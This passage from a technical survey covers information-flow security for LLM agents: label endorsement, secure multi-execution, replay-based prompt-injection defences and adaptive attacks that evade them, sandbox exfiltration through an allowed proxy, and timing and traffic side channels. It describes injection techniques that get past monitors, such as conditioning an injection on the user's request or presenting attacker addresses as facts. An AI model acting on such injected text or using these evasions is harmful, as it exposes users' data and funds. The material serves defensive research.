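Each label has an integrity part *i* and a secrecy part *s*. Endorsing a value with the label (*i*, *s*) at a new integrity level *i′* gives it the label

*pc* ⊔ (*i′*, *s*).

The secrecy part *s* carries over, so endorsing a secret can't make it public. If the program endorses a value only when some secret condition holds, the join with *pc* makes the result at least as secret as that condition. Garby and colleagues prove that noninterference still holds for secrecy, whatever the program endorses and whatever untrusted text the attacker supplies.

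The join with *pc* also limits which code can endorse. Code that a model wrote in an untrusted conversation runs with an untrusted *pc*, so an `endorse` in that code has no effect. An attacker could get around this only if an endorsement had made their text trusted before it reached the model that writes code. Garby and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version that tags each endorsed value and refuses to endorse it again.

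Another version accepts only values from a fixed list. An attacker who can choose among *n* permitted values controls at most log₂ *n* bits, although Garby and colleagues haven't yet proved this bound formally for their construction. The program has to endorse a copy of the untrusted value first, then use the copy only if it is on the list. If the program checked the original value before endorsing it, the check would make *pc* untrusted and the endorsement would have no effect.

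### Practising on mock data

Garby and colleagues wrote Randori, an agent in LLMbda. Its retry loop runs inside the language, so a failed attempt that had read an untrusted file would make every later program untrusted. Randori avoids this by practising on mock data. In practice mode, reading a file returns a placeholder and sending money does nothing. Once a program works, the model writes a final version for the real account and decides what to endorse, before any real data can influence that decision.

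The evaluation of Randori and CaMeL used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, where 16 user tasks and nine attacks make 144 combinations. Each agent was meant to attempt every combination three times. In 97 combinations, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. For example, the attack tries to steal money when the user wants only a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, a normal program for the task could carry out the attack.

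The table gives the number of runs that succeeded and 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns count the attacks that each agent resisted.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack needs a call outside the plan | Attack could use the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36/48 = 75.0% (56.1–93.9%) | 281/432 = 65.0% (58.3–71.7%) | 291/291 (96.2–100%) | 139/141 (90.0–99.8%) |
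| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 36/48 = 75.0% (55.0–95.0%) | 274/432 = 63.4% (56.6–70.2%) | 291/291 (96.2–100%) | 141/141 (92.4–100%) |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31/48 = 64.6% (42.6–86.6%) | 257/432 = 59.5% (53.3–65.7%) | 291/291 (96.2–100%) | 141/141 (92.4–100%) |
| Randori without endorsement, Qwen3.7-plus | 30/48 = 62.5% (38.3–86.7%) | 260/432 = 60.2% (53.0–67.4%) | 291/291 (96.2–100%) | 141/141 (92.4–100%) |
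| Randori without endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 | 26/48 = 54.2% (30.9–77.5%) | 243/432 = 56.2% (49.4–63.0%) | 291/291 (96.2–100%) | 141/141 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 32/48 = 66.7% (43.3–90.1%) | 96/135 = 71.1% (63.4–78.8%) | 98/99 (94.4–99.8%) | 141/141 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 34/48 = 70.8% (49.4–92.2%) | 104/144 = 72.2% (64.8–79.6%) | 240/241 (95.3–99.9%) | 138/141 (88.9–99.6%) |
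| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 18/48 = 37.5% (10.9–64.1%) | 70/233 = 30.0% (21.9–38.1%) | 97/97 (96.1–100%) | 134/134 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 18/48 = 37.5% (10.9–64.1%) | 148/357 = 41.5% (33.6–49.4%) | 216/216 (96.2–100%) | 141/141 (92.4–100%) |

With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, but the intervals are wide enough to overlap because there are only 16 different tasks. Under attack the intervals don't overlap, but the table leaves out the many CaMeL runs that failed to complete.

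The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of better tracking from that of looser rules. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner can endorse data that would otherwise fail them. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate in the absence of attacks fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, describes CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Banking may be an unusually hard case, as it was for FIDES.

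Other systems also complete fewer tasks under strict policies. TypeGuard, which checks the types in generated code, completed 15 of 21 AgentDojo tasks in the Slack workspace without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL with policies completed 7.

The security results provide little evidence about whether labels help, because almost no attacks worked even without them. CaMeL without policies resisted all but five of 622 attacks, and Randori with endorsement resisted all but two of 1,296. Writing the program before reading untrusted data stopped nearly every attack in this benchmark. AgentDojo also scores each run separately, so it couldn't detect a leak like the one in the four-line program. The argument for LLMbda's stricter tracking therefore depends on the proof rather than on these results.

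Two of CaMeL's five failures show how an attacker can gain control even when the plan is written in advance. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction to a tool. The program never changed, but whoever wrote the file could make it call those tools.

Randori's two failures came from a single combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attack replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The planner had endorsed the details from the file, so the fraudulent payment went through. Without endorsement, the agent blocks the fraudulent payment, but it can't pay a genuine bill from the file either. CaMeL's designers consider this attack outside their system's scope.

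*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls such tasks the deepest open problem for defences of this kind, because the agent has to take a consequential action based on untrusted data. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the data, but an attacker can try to deceive the user. Nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can perform securely.

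## Comparing executions: self-composition, multi-execution and replay

Labels follow data through a single run. Running an agent twice shows more directly whether a secret, or a stranger's text, changes what the agent does. A developer can do this with a mathematical description of the agent, or with real copies while the agent works. Several recent defences against prompt injection use a looser version of the second approach.

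### Two copies in one solver query

Self-composition joins two copies of a program into one and adds a check that compares their results. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk gave the technique its name in 2004, and Terauchi and Aiken developed it further in 2005. Suppose the calendar assistant were this short function, and that 10:00, 11:00 or both are free:

```
def offer(free10, free11, interview):
    if free11 and (interview or not free10): return "11:00"
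    return "10:00"
```

The combined program gives both copies the same free slots but lets the secret differ:

```
a = offer(free10, free11, interview1)
b = offer(free10, free11, interview2)
assert a == b
```

The assertion is an ordinary safety property, because a single run of the combined program is enough to break it. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can look for such a run. Writing *f* and *g* for "10:00 is free" and "11:00 is free", and *i₁* and *i₂* for the two secrets, the query is whether any values satisfy

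(*f* ∨ *g*) ∧ [*g* ∧ (*i₁* ∨ ¬*f*)] ≠ [*g* ∧ (*i₂* ∨ ¬*f*)].

The two sides differ if both slots are free, *i₁* is false and *i₂* is true, as in runs A and B. If the programmer deletes `interview or` from the function, both sides become *g* ∧ ¬*f*, so the query has no solution. This proves that the repaired function is secure for every calendar it can receive.

Pandey and colleagues checked their ladder of monitors with a tool that works on this principle. It searches runs up to a fixed length for a smallest violation and identifies the extra observation a monitor would need to detect it. The search represents the agent as a few variables and rules for how each action changes them.

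The weights of an open large language model provide a comparable description in principle, but the query would contain two copies of billions of arithmetic operations and range over every possible prompt, which is far beyond what solvers can handle. Developers who use a model through a company's servers don't have the weights.

Self-composition is still useful for the code around the model. The solver can treat the model as an unknown function *M*, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. If the code passes *M* only the request and the free slots, both copies compute *M*(request, free slots), so the offers match for any *M*. If the model samples its output, the random draws count as another input shared by both copies. If the code passes *M* the whole calendar, the solver can find a function that leaks the reason, but this doesn't show whether the real model leaks it.

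### One copy per security level

Secure multi-execution runs real copies of a program and controls what each one reads and sends. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposed running one copy for each security level. Each copy receives real inputs from its own level and below, and default values in place of anything more secret. Only the copy at an output's level can send that output.

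For the calendar assistant, the high copy reads the real calendar and writes to the user, Ana. The low copy reads a version with every reason replaced by the word "busy" and writes to her colleague.

| | Run A: ordinary meeting | Run B: interview |
|---|---|---|
| High copy reads | free slots, "meeting" | free slots, "interview" |
| High copy's offer to the colleague | 10:00, discarded | 11:00, discarded |
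| Low copy reads | free slots, "busy" | free slots, "busy" |
| Low copy's offer to the colleague | 10:00, sent | 10:00, sent |

The colleague can't learn the reason, because the copy that writes to them never received it. *Secure multi-execution through static program transformation* (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, 2012) describes the two guarantees. Every program run this way is noninterfering, and a program that was already noninterfering behaves as before. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the method to programs that deliberately release some information.

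Multi-execution doesn't require looking inside the program, so it suits black boxes such as language models. A monitor that sees only one run must determine whether a message leaks. Multi-execution avoids this limit by replacing the message with one that can't leak. Later versions enforce other information-flow requirements by changing the code that feeds inputs to the copies and selects their outputs.

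Watching several copies without replacing their outputs achieves less. The monitors that Aceto and colleagues generate give correct verdicts and report every violation in the runs they observe. But their verdicts cover only those runs, and they don't repair the violations they report.

### What happens when the program is an agent

Tools with side effects are the first difficulty. If both copies book a meeting room, Ana gets two rooms. Devriese and Piessens's rules avoid this for ordinary programs by letting only one copy perform each effect. Under these rules, copies at higher secrecy levels reuse inputs fetched by copies at lower levels. For an agent, the low copy would search the web and the high copy would read the results. But the high copy may need a different search because of what it read in the calendar. It can't run that search, since the query would reach the website, and the low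 copy's results may be useless to it.

The copies can also contradict each other. In run B, the high copy may tell Ana that it offered her colleague 11:00 when the low copy actually offered 10:00. The low copy has no information about the interview, so it can't avoid a slot that would leave Ana no time to prepare.

Randomness doesn't weaken the secrecy guarantee as long as the low copy's random draws are independent of the secret, because its messages then have the same distribution whatever the secret is (a total variation distance of zero). It does, however, make contradictions between the copies more common. If each copy tosses its own coin to choose between two slots, Ana's summary is wrong half the time. Having both copies use the same toss helps only while they are reading similar text.

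The guarantee about unchanged behaviour is of little use for a language model, which is rarely exactly noninterfering. If a file is missing, the low copy might even ask Ana where it is.

The number of model calls grows with the number of levels, so two levels take roughly twice as many calls as one. If three colleagues may see different parts of the calendar, the assistant needs three restricted copies as well as the one that serves Ana.

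Multi-execution can also enforce integrity. A trusted copy of the agent reads placeholders instead of untrusted text, and only that copy may make payments. An injection then can't affect a payment, but neither can a genuine bill, so this approach fails on the same bill-payment task as strict labels.

### Replaying the agent to detect injections

Replay defences also run the agent on altered input, but they use the result only to check the call the agent proposed in its normal run. The agent can therefore act on the full text of an email. For example, an agent summarising Ana's inbox might read an injected instruction to send her notes to an attacker.

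*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the user's request from the second run. This masked run sees the same tool results under a neutral prompt that asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds. If the masked run also emails the attacker, the call evidently didn't need Ana's request, and MELON stops the agent. MELON compares each proposed call with all calls from the masked runs so far, because the normal run may take longer to reach the injection. Two calls match if their similarity score exceeds 0.8. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients.

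*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request and weakens the untrusted text instead. A language model rewrites tool results so that they read less like commands. For example, it turns an order to send a report into a third-person remark about what the text recommends. The second run keeps the agent's earlier actions and replaces only the tool results. If the agent proposes the same call in this run, AttriGuard allows it. If the agent proposes the same tool with different arguments, another model decides whether the call fits the user's task. If the agent doesn't propose the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns a warning.

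CausalArmor recalculates the probability of the proposed call without generating a new one. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove one piece *X* of the context *C* at a time, either the user's request or a tool result, and compute

Δ(*X*) = [log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)] / |*Y*|.

Here *Y* is the proposed output and |*Y*| is its length in tokens. If a tool result scores higher than the user's request, CausalArmor has a model strip instructions from that result, hides the agent's later reasoning and asks for a new action. It runs this check only before consequential calls and uses a smaller model to compute the probabilities.

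AgentSentry combines both kinds of change. At each point where a tool result arrives, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use up to four trial runs that execute no tools:

| | Original tool result | Tool result without the suspect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Agent proposes emailing the attacker | Agent continues the summary |
| A probe asking whether the text tries to control the agent | Model reports the injection and the call it asks for | Model reports no such call |

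AgentSentry raises an alarm if removing the suspect passages eliminates both the agent's proposed call and the call found by the probe, as it does here. It also checks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results and for calls that match an earlier injection. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. In one test, AgentSentry completed 92.3% of attacked tasks this way, but only 55.4% when it stopped at each alarm.

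### Results on standard attacks

All four defences stopped nearly every standard attack in their own tests on AgentDojo. Each arrow runs from the result without the defence to the result with it, and cost is relative to an undefended agent.

| Defence and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | about 2× model calls |
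| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8× time |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 2.9× time |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.2× time |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 85.6% → 80.4% | 2.2× time |

The rows aren't directly comparable because they use different models, attacks and versions of the benchmark. He and colleagues also measured AttriGuard's time during attacks, while the times for CausalArmor and AgentSentry come from harmless tasks. He and colleagues left out 62 of 944 attack cases because the attack needs no tool call or the user has told the agent to follow whatever instructions a text contains. MELON's nine false alarms in 97 harmless tasks all came from tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a text in this way, and Zhu and colleagues argue that such tasks are dangerous anyway.

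Zhang and colleagues ran all four defences under the same conditions. The table gives their results for GPT-4o. "Interventions" is the share of harmless tasks in which the defence stepped in.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Interventions | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 0% | 50.4% | 26.2% |
| MELON | 56.7% | 23.7% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
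| CausalArmor | 71.1% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 12.2% |
| AttriGuard | 73.2% | 25.8% | 72.3% | 4.2% |
| AgentSentry | 76.3% | 2.1% | 74.1% | 0% |

The three older defences did worse here than in their own papers, and CausalArmor did much worse. Zhang and colleagues built the system that did best, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the others. None of the 949 attacks on it succeeded, which puts the success rate below 0.39% at 95% confidence for attacks of the same kind.

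### Attackers who know about the replay

An attacker who knows the defence can write text that affects the agent differently in the two runs. For example, an injection might evade MELON by taking effect only when the user's original request is present, so the masked run would make no matching call.

He and colleagues tested this kind of attacker with an automated search on 61 AgentDojo cases. The search had a description of the defence, saw which calls it blocked, and could try 200 versions of each attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON had stopped every standard attack on these cases, but the search succeeded in 50 of the 61. Against AttriGuard, it succeeded in four, and in six when the agent used Llama 3.3 70B. With 500 tries on Gemini, the count rose to 55 for MELON and stayed at four for AttriGuard.

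All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The search had reduced the injection to a hint that more information was available there. The hint contained no command to weaken, and visiting the site was a plausible step in the user's task, so the agent visited it in the second run too.

Zhang and colleagues modified attacks by hand to exploit particular parts of AgentSentry. Of the 36 they modified, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and two of those got past AgentSentry. Both presented the attacker's address as an ordinary fact about the recipient. A separate test spread attacks over longer tasks, with up to 24 steps between the injection and the harm. AgentSentry failed in 11 of 96 cases, CausalArmor in 37 and AttriGuard in 71. MELON failed in 32 and blocked the message the user wanted in every case.

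Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which another language model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalogue to attack the agent. CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker adapts to the conversation, which is a weaker test than a search for attacks guided by the defence's decisions.

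### Why passing a replay does not prove noninterference

A replay defence executes the call from the normal run, which read the forbidden text, whereas multi-execution executes the call from a copy that never read it. The replay shows at most that the same call also appears under one particular alteration, but noninterference requires the same result for every text the stranger could have written.

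Suppose Ana asks the agent to email Ben, and a stranger's message falsely states that Ben has a new address. The message contains no instruction for MELON's masked run to carry out, so that run sends no email. AttriGuard's rewriting keeps the false address, and the second run uses it too. AgentSentry finds no attempt to control the agent, so it removes nothing. CausalArmor might flag the message, but its cleaning step removes instructions and is supposed to keep facts. With any of these defenses, the stranger can still determine who receives the email.

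These defences don't address confidentiality when there is no attacker either. The assistant can offer 11:00 because of an interview even when the calendar contains no injection. AttriGuard's second run, for example, still reads about the interview and can make the same offer.

He and colleagues tested an option closer to multi-execution, in which the agent acts on the rewritten text alone. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% for the full system. This still isn't noninterference, because the rewritten text depends on what the stranger wrote.

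Two of the papers include mathematical guarantees, but for something else. Zhu and colleagues call MELON provable because of a bound on a version that averages the verdicts of *n* different masking prompts. If the average similarity is μ for a given kind of call and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²).

With 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and average similarities of 0.3 for harmless calls and 0.7 for malicious ones, the bound is about 0.00034. The paper gives 0.00018, which doesn't follow from its formula. The bound requires the prompts to give independent results and malicious calls to have an average similarity above the threshold. An attacker who makes the masked runs behave differently breaks the second condition.

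The bound for CausalArmor says that an attack on an agent that takes *T* steps and has *m* possible malicious actions succeeds with probability at most

*Tm* exp(−(β + γ)).

β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action after the suspect text is removed, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound is 0.2% if β + γ is 10. If β + γ is 3, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The proof assumes that both β and γ are positive for every malicious action. This amounts to assuming that cleaning works, so the proof can't establish that the scores find the right text to clean. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction so thinly that no single piece scores highly.

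### How many runs a test needs

A tester who only wants to measure a leak can run the agent many times with each of two secrets and compare how often a chosen event occurs, such as the agent offering 11:00. Repetition is necessary even at settings meant to remove randomness. He et al. still saw results vary between runs at such settings, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different machines.

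If the true rates are *p* and *q*, the number of runs needed for each secret is approximately

*n* = (*z₁* + *z₂*)² [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

For a two-sided test at 5% significance, *z₁* is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, *z₂* is 0.84. To distinguish a rate of 50% from 55%, the tester needs

2.80² × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

runs with each secret. Distinguishing 50% from 51% takes about 39,200, because the number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

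Testing more situations raises the number of runs needed again. With 1,000 pairs of calendars at 5% significance, a perfectly secure assistant would trigger about 50 false alarms. Dividing the significance level by 1,000 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it raises *z₁* to about 4.06. Distinguishing 50% from 55% then takes about 4,800 runs per calendar, or roughly 9.6 million runs in total.

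Testing for an event that should never happen takes fewer runs than comparing rates. If about 3,000 runs produce no leak, the leak rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Both tests cover only the chosen event.

A developer who can read the model's probabilities can sometimes avoid sampling. If the reply is just "10:00" or "11:00", the developer can calculate the exact probability of each reply for both calendars and subtract. An agent that writes long messages and makes many tool calls has too many possible runs for this calculation, so the developer must sample.

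## Operating-system isolation, timing and shared resources

Comparing an agent's messages and tool calls misses information that leaks by other routes, such as how long the agent takes to reply. These routes run through the operating system, the hardware and the service that hosts the model. Researchers have studied such leaks since the early 1970s, when programs belonging to different people already shared one computer.

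### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Leaks are harder to detect than malfunctions because they usually leave no evidence, such as wrong results.

Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels are things the program can change and another program can read, such as a temporary file. A file lock also works. If the system prevents two programs from using the same file at once, one program can signal a bit by holding the file open or closing it, and the other can read the bit by trying to open it.
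- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill. It can encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody meant for communication. For example, a program can vary its use of the disk, and another program can notice its own work slowing down.

Later authors also apply the term "covert channel" to hidden storage channels, and use "timing channel" for leaks through speed or delay. The calendar assistant leaks through a legitimate channel when it offers 11:00 because of an interview, and through a timing channel when it merely takes longer to reply on interview days.

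Lampson considers it impractical to confine a program by forbidding it to call any other program. The alternative is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and to have the system enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much the channels carry. Noise alone doesn't close a channel, because a program with even a small effect on the system can eventually get data through by using a suitable code.

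### What containers and allow-lists enforce

Current agent products combine several kinds of isolation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe examples.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Which requests a program may make to the kernel, the core of the operating system | seccomp, in Codex on Linux |
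| Process sandbox | Which files and network connections a program can reach | bubblewrap, in Claude Code and Codex on Linux |
| Container | Everything outside a temporary file system, with an extra layer of software in front of the host's kernel | gVisor, for code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers |
| Virtual machine | Everything outside a separate system with its own kernel, except folders the user has shared | Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work |
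| Network allow-list | Which hosts a program can contact | Optional in Codex, where commands have no network access by default |

These are mostly access rules, and a single run is enough to show that a program broke one. A virtual machine enforces the same type of rule more robustly than a process sandbox, because the program has no direct access to the host's kernel. Sandboxes also vary in how much of the agent they cover. In Anthropic's desktop application, shell commands and code that the model writes run inside the virtual machine, while the agent loop, the file tools and web fetching run outside it under separate controls.

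Isolation gives a stronger guarantee when the secret never enters the sandbox. Codex's cloud service makes configured secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine. An agent can't reveal a password if nothing in its environment depends on the password's value. This approach can't protect data the agent needs for its work, such as the calendar.

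Anthropic describes a case in which an attacker extracted data from Cowork even though its network rule worked as designed. The allow-list had to include Anthropic's own servers for the product to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

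Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which rejects any request that doesn't carry the virtual machine's own session token. This better access rule stops the attack, but it would not stop the calendar assistant from sending a colleague "11:00" because of an interview, if the message went through an approved mail server with valid credentials. Claude Code's built-in proxy has even less information, because it checks the host name without decrypting the traffic, so Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out.

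### The proof for the seL4 kernel

Researchers have proved that one operating-system kernel meets a requirement that compares runs. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the 8,830 lines of C in seL4, a small general-purpose kernel. The kernel divides the computer into partitions, and a policy specifies which partitions may send information to which others.

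Take a partition *p*, a state *s* and a number of steps *n*. Let *R* contain the scheduler and every partition that the policy allows to influence *p* during those steps, directly or through others. The requirement is that for all reachable states *s* and *t*,

(*s* ∼ᵣ *t* for every *r* in *R*) ⟹ *s′* ∼ₚ *t′*,

where *s′* and *t′* are any states the system can reach from *s* and *t* in *n* steps, and ∼ᵣ means that the two states look the same to partition *r*. So if two states differ only in partitions that may not influence *p*, then *p* can't tell them apart later. Murray and colleagues prove this by unwinding, one step at a time.

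Murray and colleagues carried out the proof on an abstract specification of the kernel, which is much simpler than the code. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the code refines the specification. Refinement can break secrecy if the specification leaves open choices that a program can observe, so the team first had to remove all of them. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The information-flow proof itself took 26, and a new scheduler took the other two.

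The work uncovered leaks that surprised longtime seL4 users. For example, a partition that deletes its own reference to an object can learn whether another partition still has one, because seL4 destroys an object when the last reference to it disappears. Murray and colleagues prevent this by requiring a spare reference that no partition can delete.

The proof covers only systems set up in a particular way:

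- Partitions take turns in a fixed order, each with a fixed time slice, so no partition's activity affects which one runs next.
- The timer is the only device that may interrupt the processor. Drivers for other devices have to keep checking for new data.
- Communication links between partitions stay in place after the system starts.
- Devices can't write to memory directly, and the computer has one processor.

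It also assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct.

The proof does not cover timing channels because its model of the machine has no fine-grained clock. One such channel is the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The data one partition leaves there can change how fast the next partition runs. A partition can also overrun its turn slightly by making a system call just before the turn ends. Murray and colleagues list remedies, such as clearing the cache at every switch or dividing it between partitions, but each reduces performance. They argue that on ordinary hardware, system designers can at best expect to reduce how much information these channels carry.

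*Time Protection* (2018) argues that operating systems should prevent timing leaks just as they prevent unauthorised access to memory. It presents a version of seL4 that does this and tests it on Arm and x86 processors. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that such protection can be proved for hardware that honours a stated contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, 2023) models the hardware and the protective mechanisms in a form designed to connect to the existing seL4 proofs. It describes storage channels as a solved problem for seL4 but notes that no comparable proof exists for timing channels.

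### What a kernel proof gives an agent

A kernel like this could enforce one of the better designs for the calendar assistant. One partition holds the full calendar and passes only the free slots to a second partition, which writes and sends the offer. A partition can run a whole Linux system, so the agent could keep its usual tools. The second partition can't read the reasons for the busy slots from the first partition's memory, even if an injection controls what it does.

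The guarantee does not cover what the first partition sends to the second. The policy allows the first partition to influence the second, so the first belongs to *R*, and the requirement applies only to pairs of states in which the first partition's contents are the same. It therefore does not apply to two states that differ in why a slot is busy. If the code that extracts the free slots also passes on the word "interview", the kernel still meets the requirement. Somebody has to verify that code separately, which is feasible if it is short and contains no language model.

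In the ordinary design, one agent reads the calendar and writes the email, so everything is in one partition. The policy must let that partition send email, and the proof does not limit what the email contains.

Most agents also send their whole context to a model on another company's servers. The kernel on the user's machine cannot control what happens there or who can observe the connection.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

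Model services usually stream a reply in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the text of these pieces but not their size or timing, which an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network can record.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such an observer could pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering. They sent each of 28 models 100 versions of a question on this topic, 100 times each, and 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings and tested them on held-out versions of the question. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 models on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of target conversations detected). Its lowest score was 71%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

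A real observer would be looking for rare conversations. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, the classifiers could detect a fifth of the targets for 17 models with no false alarms. The test set is too small to support this projection. A classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.026%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

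They also tested three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them unusually well:

| Remedy | Host | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending several tokens at a time worked much better for most other models. Fake packets preserve the speed of the reply but double or triple the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. The results for the 28 models predate these fixes.

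Agents may be easier than chatbots to recognise from their traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) attributes this to agents' varied outputs, which produce distinctive bursts of traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that AgentPrint, the method from the 2025 paper, identifies which agent produced a traffic recording with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect.

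Traffic can also reveal what a group of agents is working on. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. From packet sizes, directions and times, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six types of request was made with 76.7% accuracy. It identified which of ten types of task the agents were working on with up to 90.7% accuracy. Traffic from one agent in a group was enough to detect the task.

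These conditions favoured the observer because Pouryousef and colleagues hosted the models themselves, used only 60 different prompts for the single-model exchanges, and gave the classifier a list of every possible answer in advance. Real traffic would also include tasks that aren't on the list.

If the calendar assistant makes an extra call to the model on interview days, such an observer could see the call in the traffic and learn something from it, even if the emails in runs A and B were identical. A specification that covers this leak needs an observer like Dongol's step-level attacker, who sees when each step happens.

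### Shared prompt caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it generates its first token. Providers often store the results, and when a later prompt starts with the same text, the model can skip that part and reply sooner. If customers share this store, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching shared between accounts, in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 of the second account's response times with 250 for fresh random prompts. If the first account cannot affect the second, both sets of times come from the same distribution. This condition is probabilistic noninterference with response time as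 the observation, and a clear difference between the two sets refutes it.

Gu and colleagues required a *p*-value below 10⁻⁸, which makes a false alarm very unlikely. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI, for instance, did so for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, but kept GPT-4o mini's cache within each organisation. For the shared caches that could be timed from outside, response times distinguished cached prompts from uncached ones with an average precision of 0.71 to 0.90, so a single measurement was informative but not conclusive. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem.

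Another company's software can undo such a fix. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. None shared a cache between accounts that contacted it directly, but all three showed signs of sharing when the accounts went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials by default, so each provider treated all OpenRouter users as one organisation.

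The evidence was strong for Groq, which reported cached text in every test between accounts, and for Fireworks, where the times differed clearly. For OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit the cache. That is below Fahey's threshold for detection, although prompts made of random letters should never match by accident. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider credentials.

Giving every user a separate cache closes this channel but wastes computation. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that this kind of isolation raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters under moderate load. Their alternative keeps the shared cache and, when necessary, delays the reply until it would have arrived without the cache, while the processor works on other requests. The delay applies Lampson's idea of slowing a program down to control what it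 puts into a covert channel.

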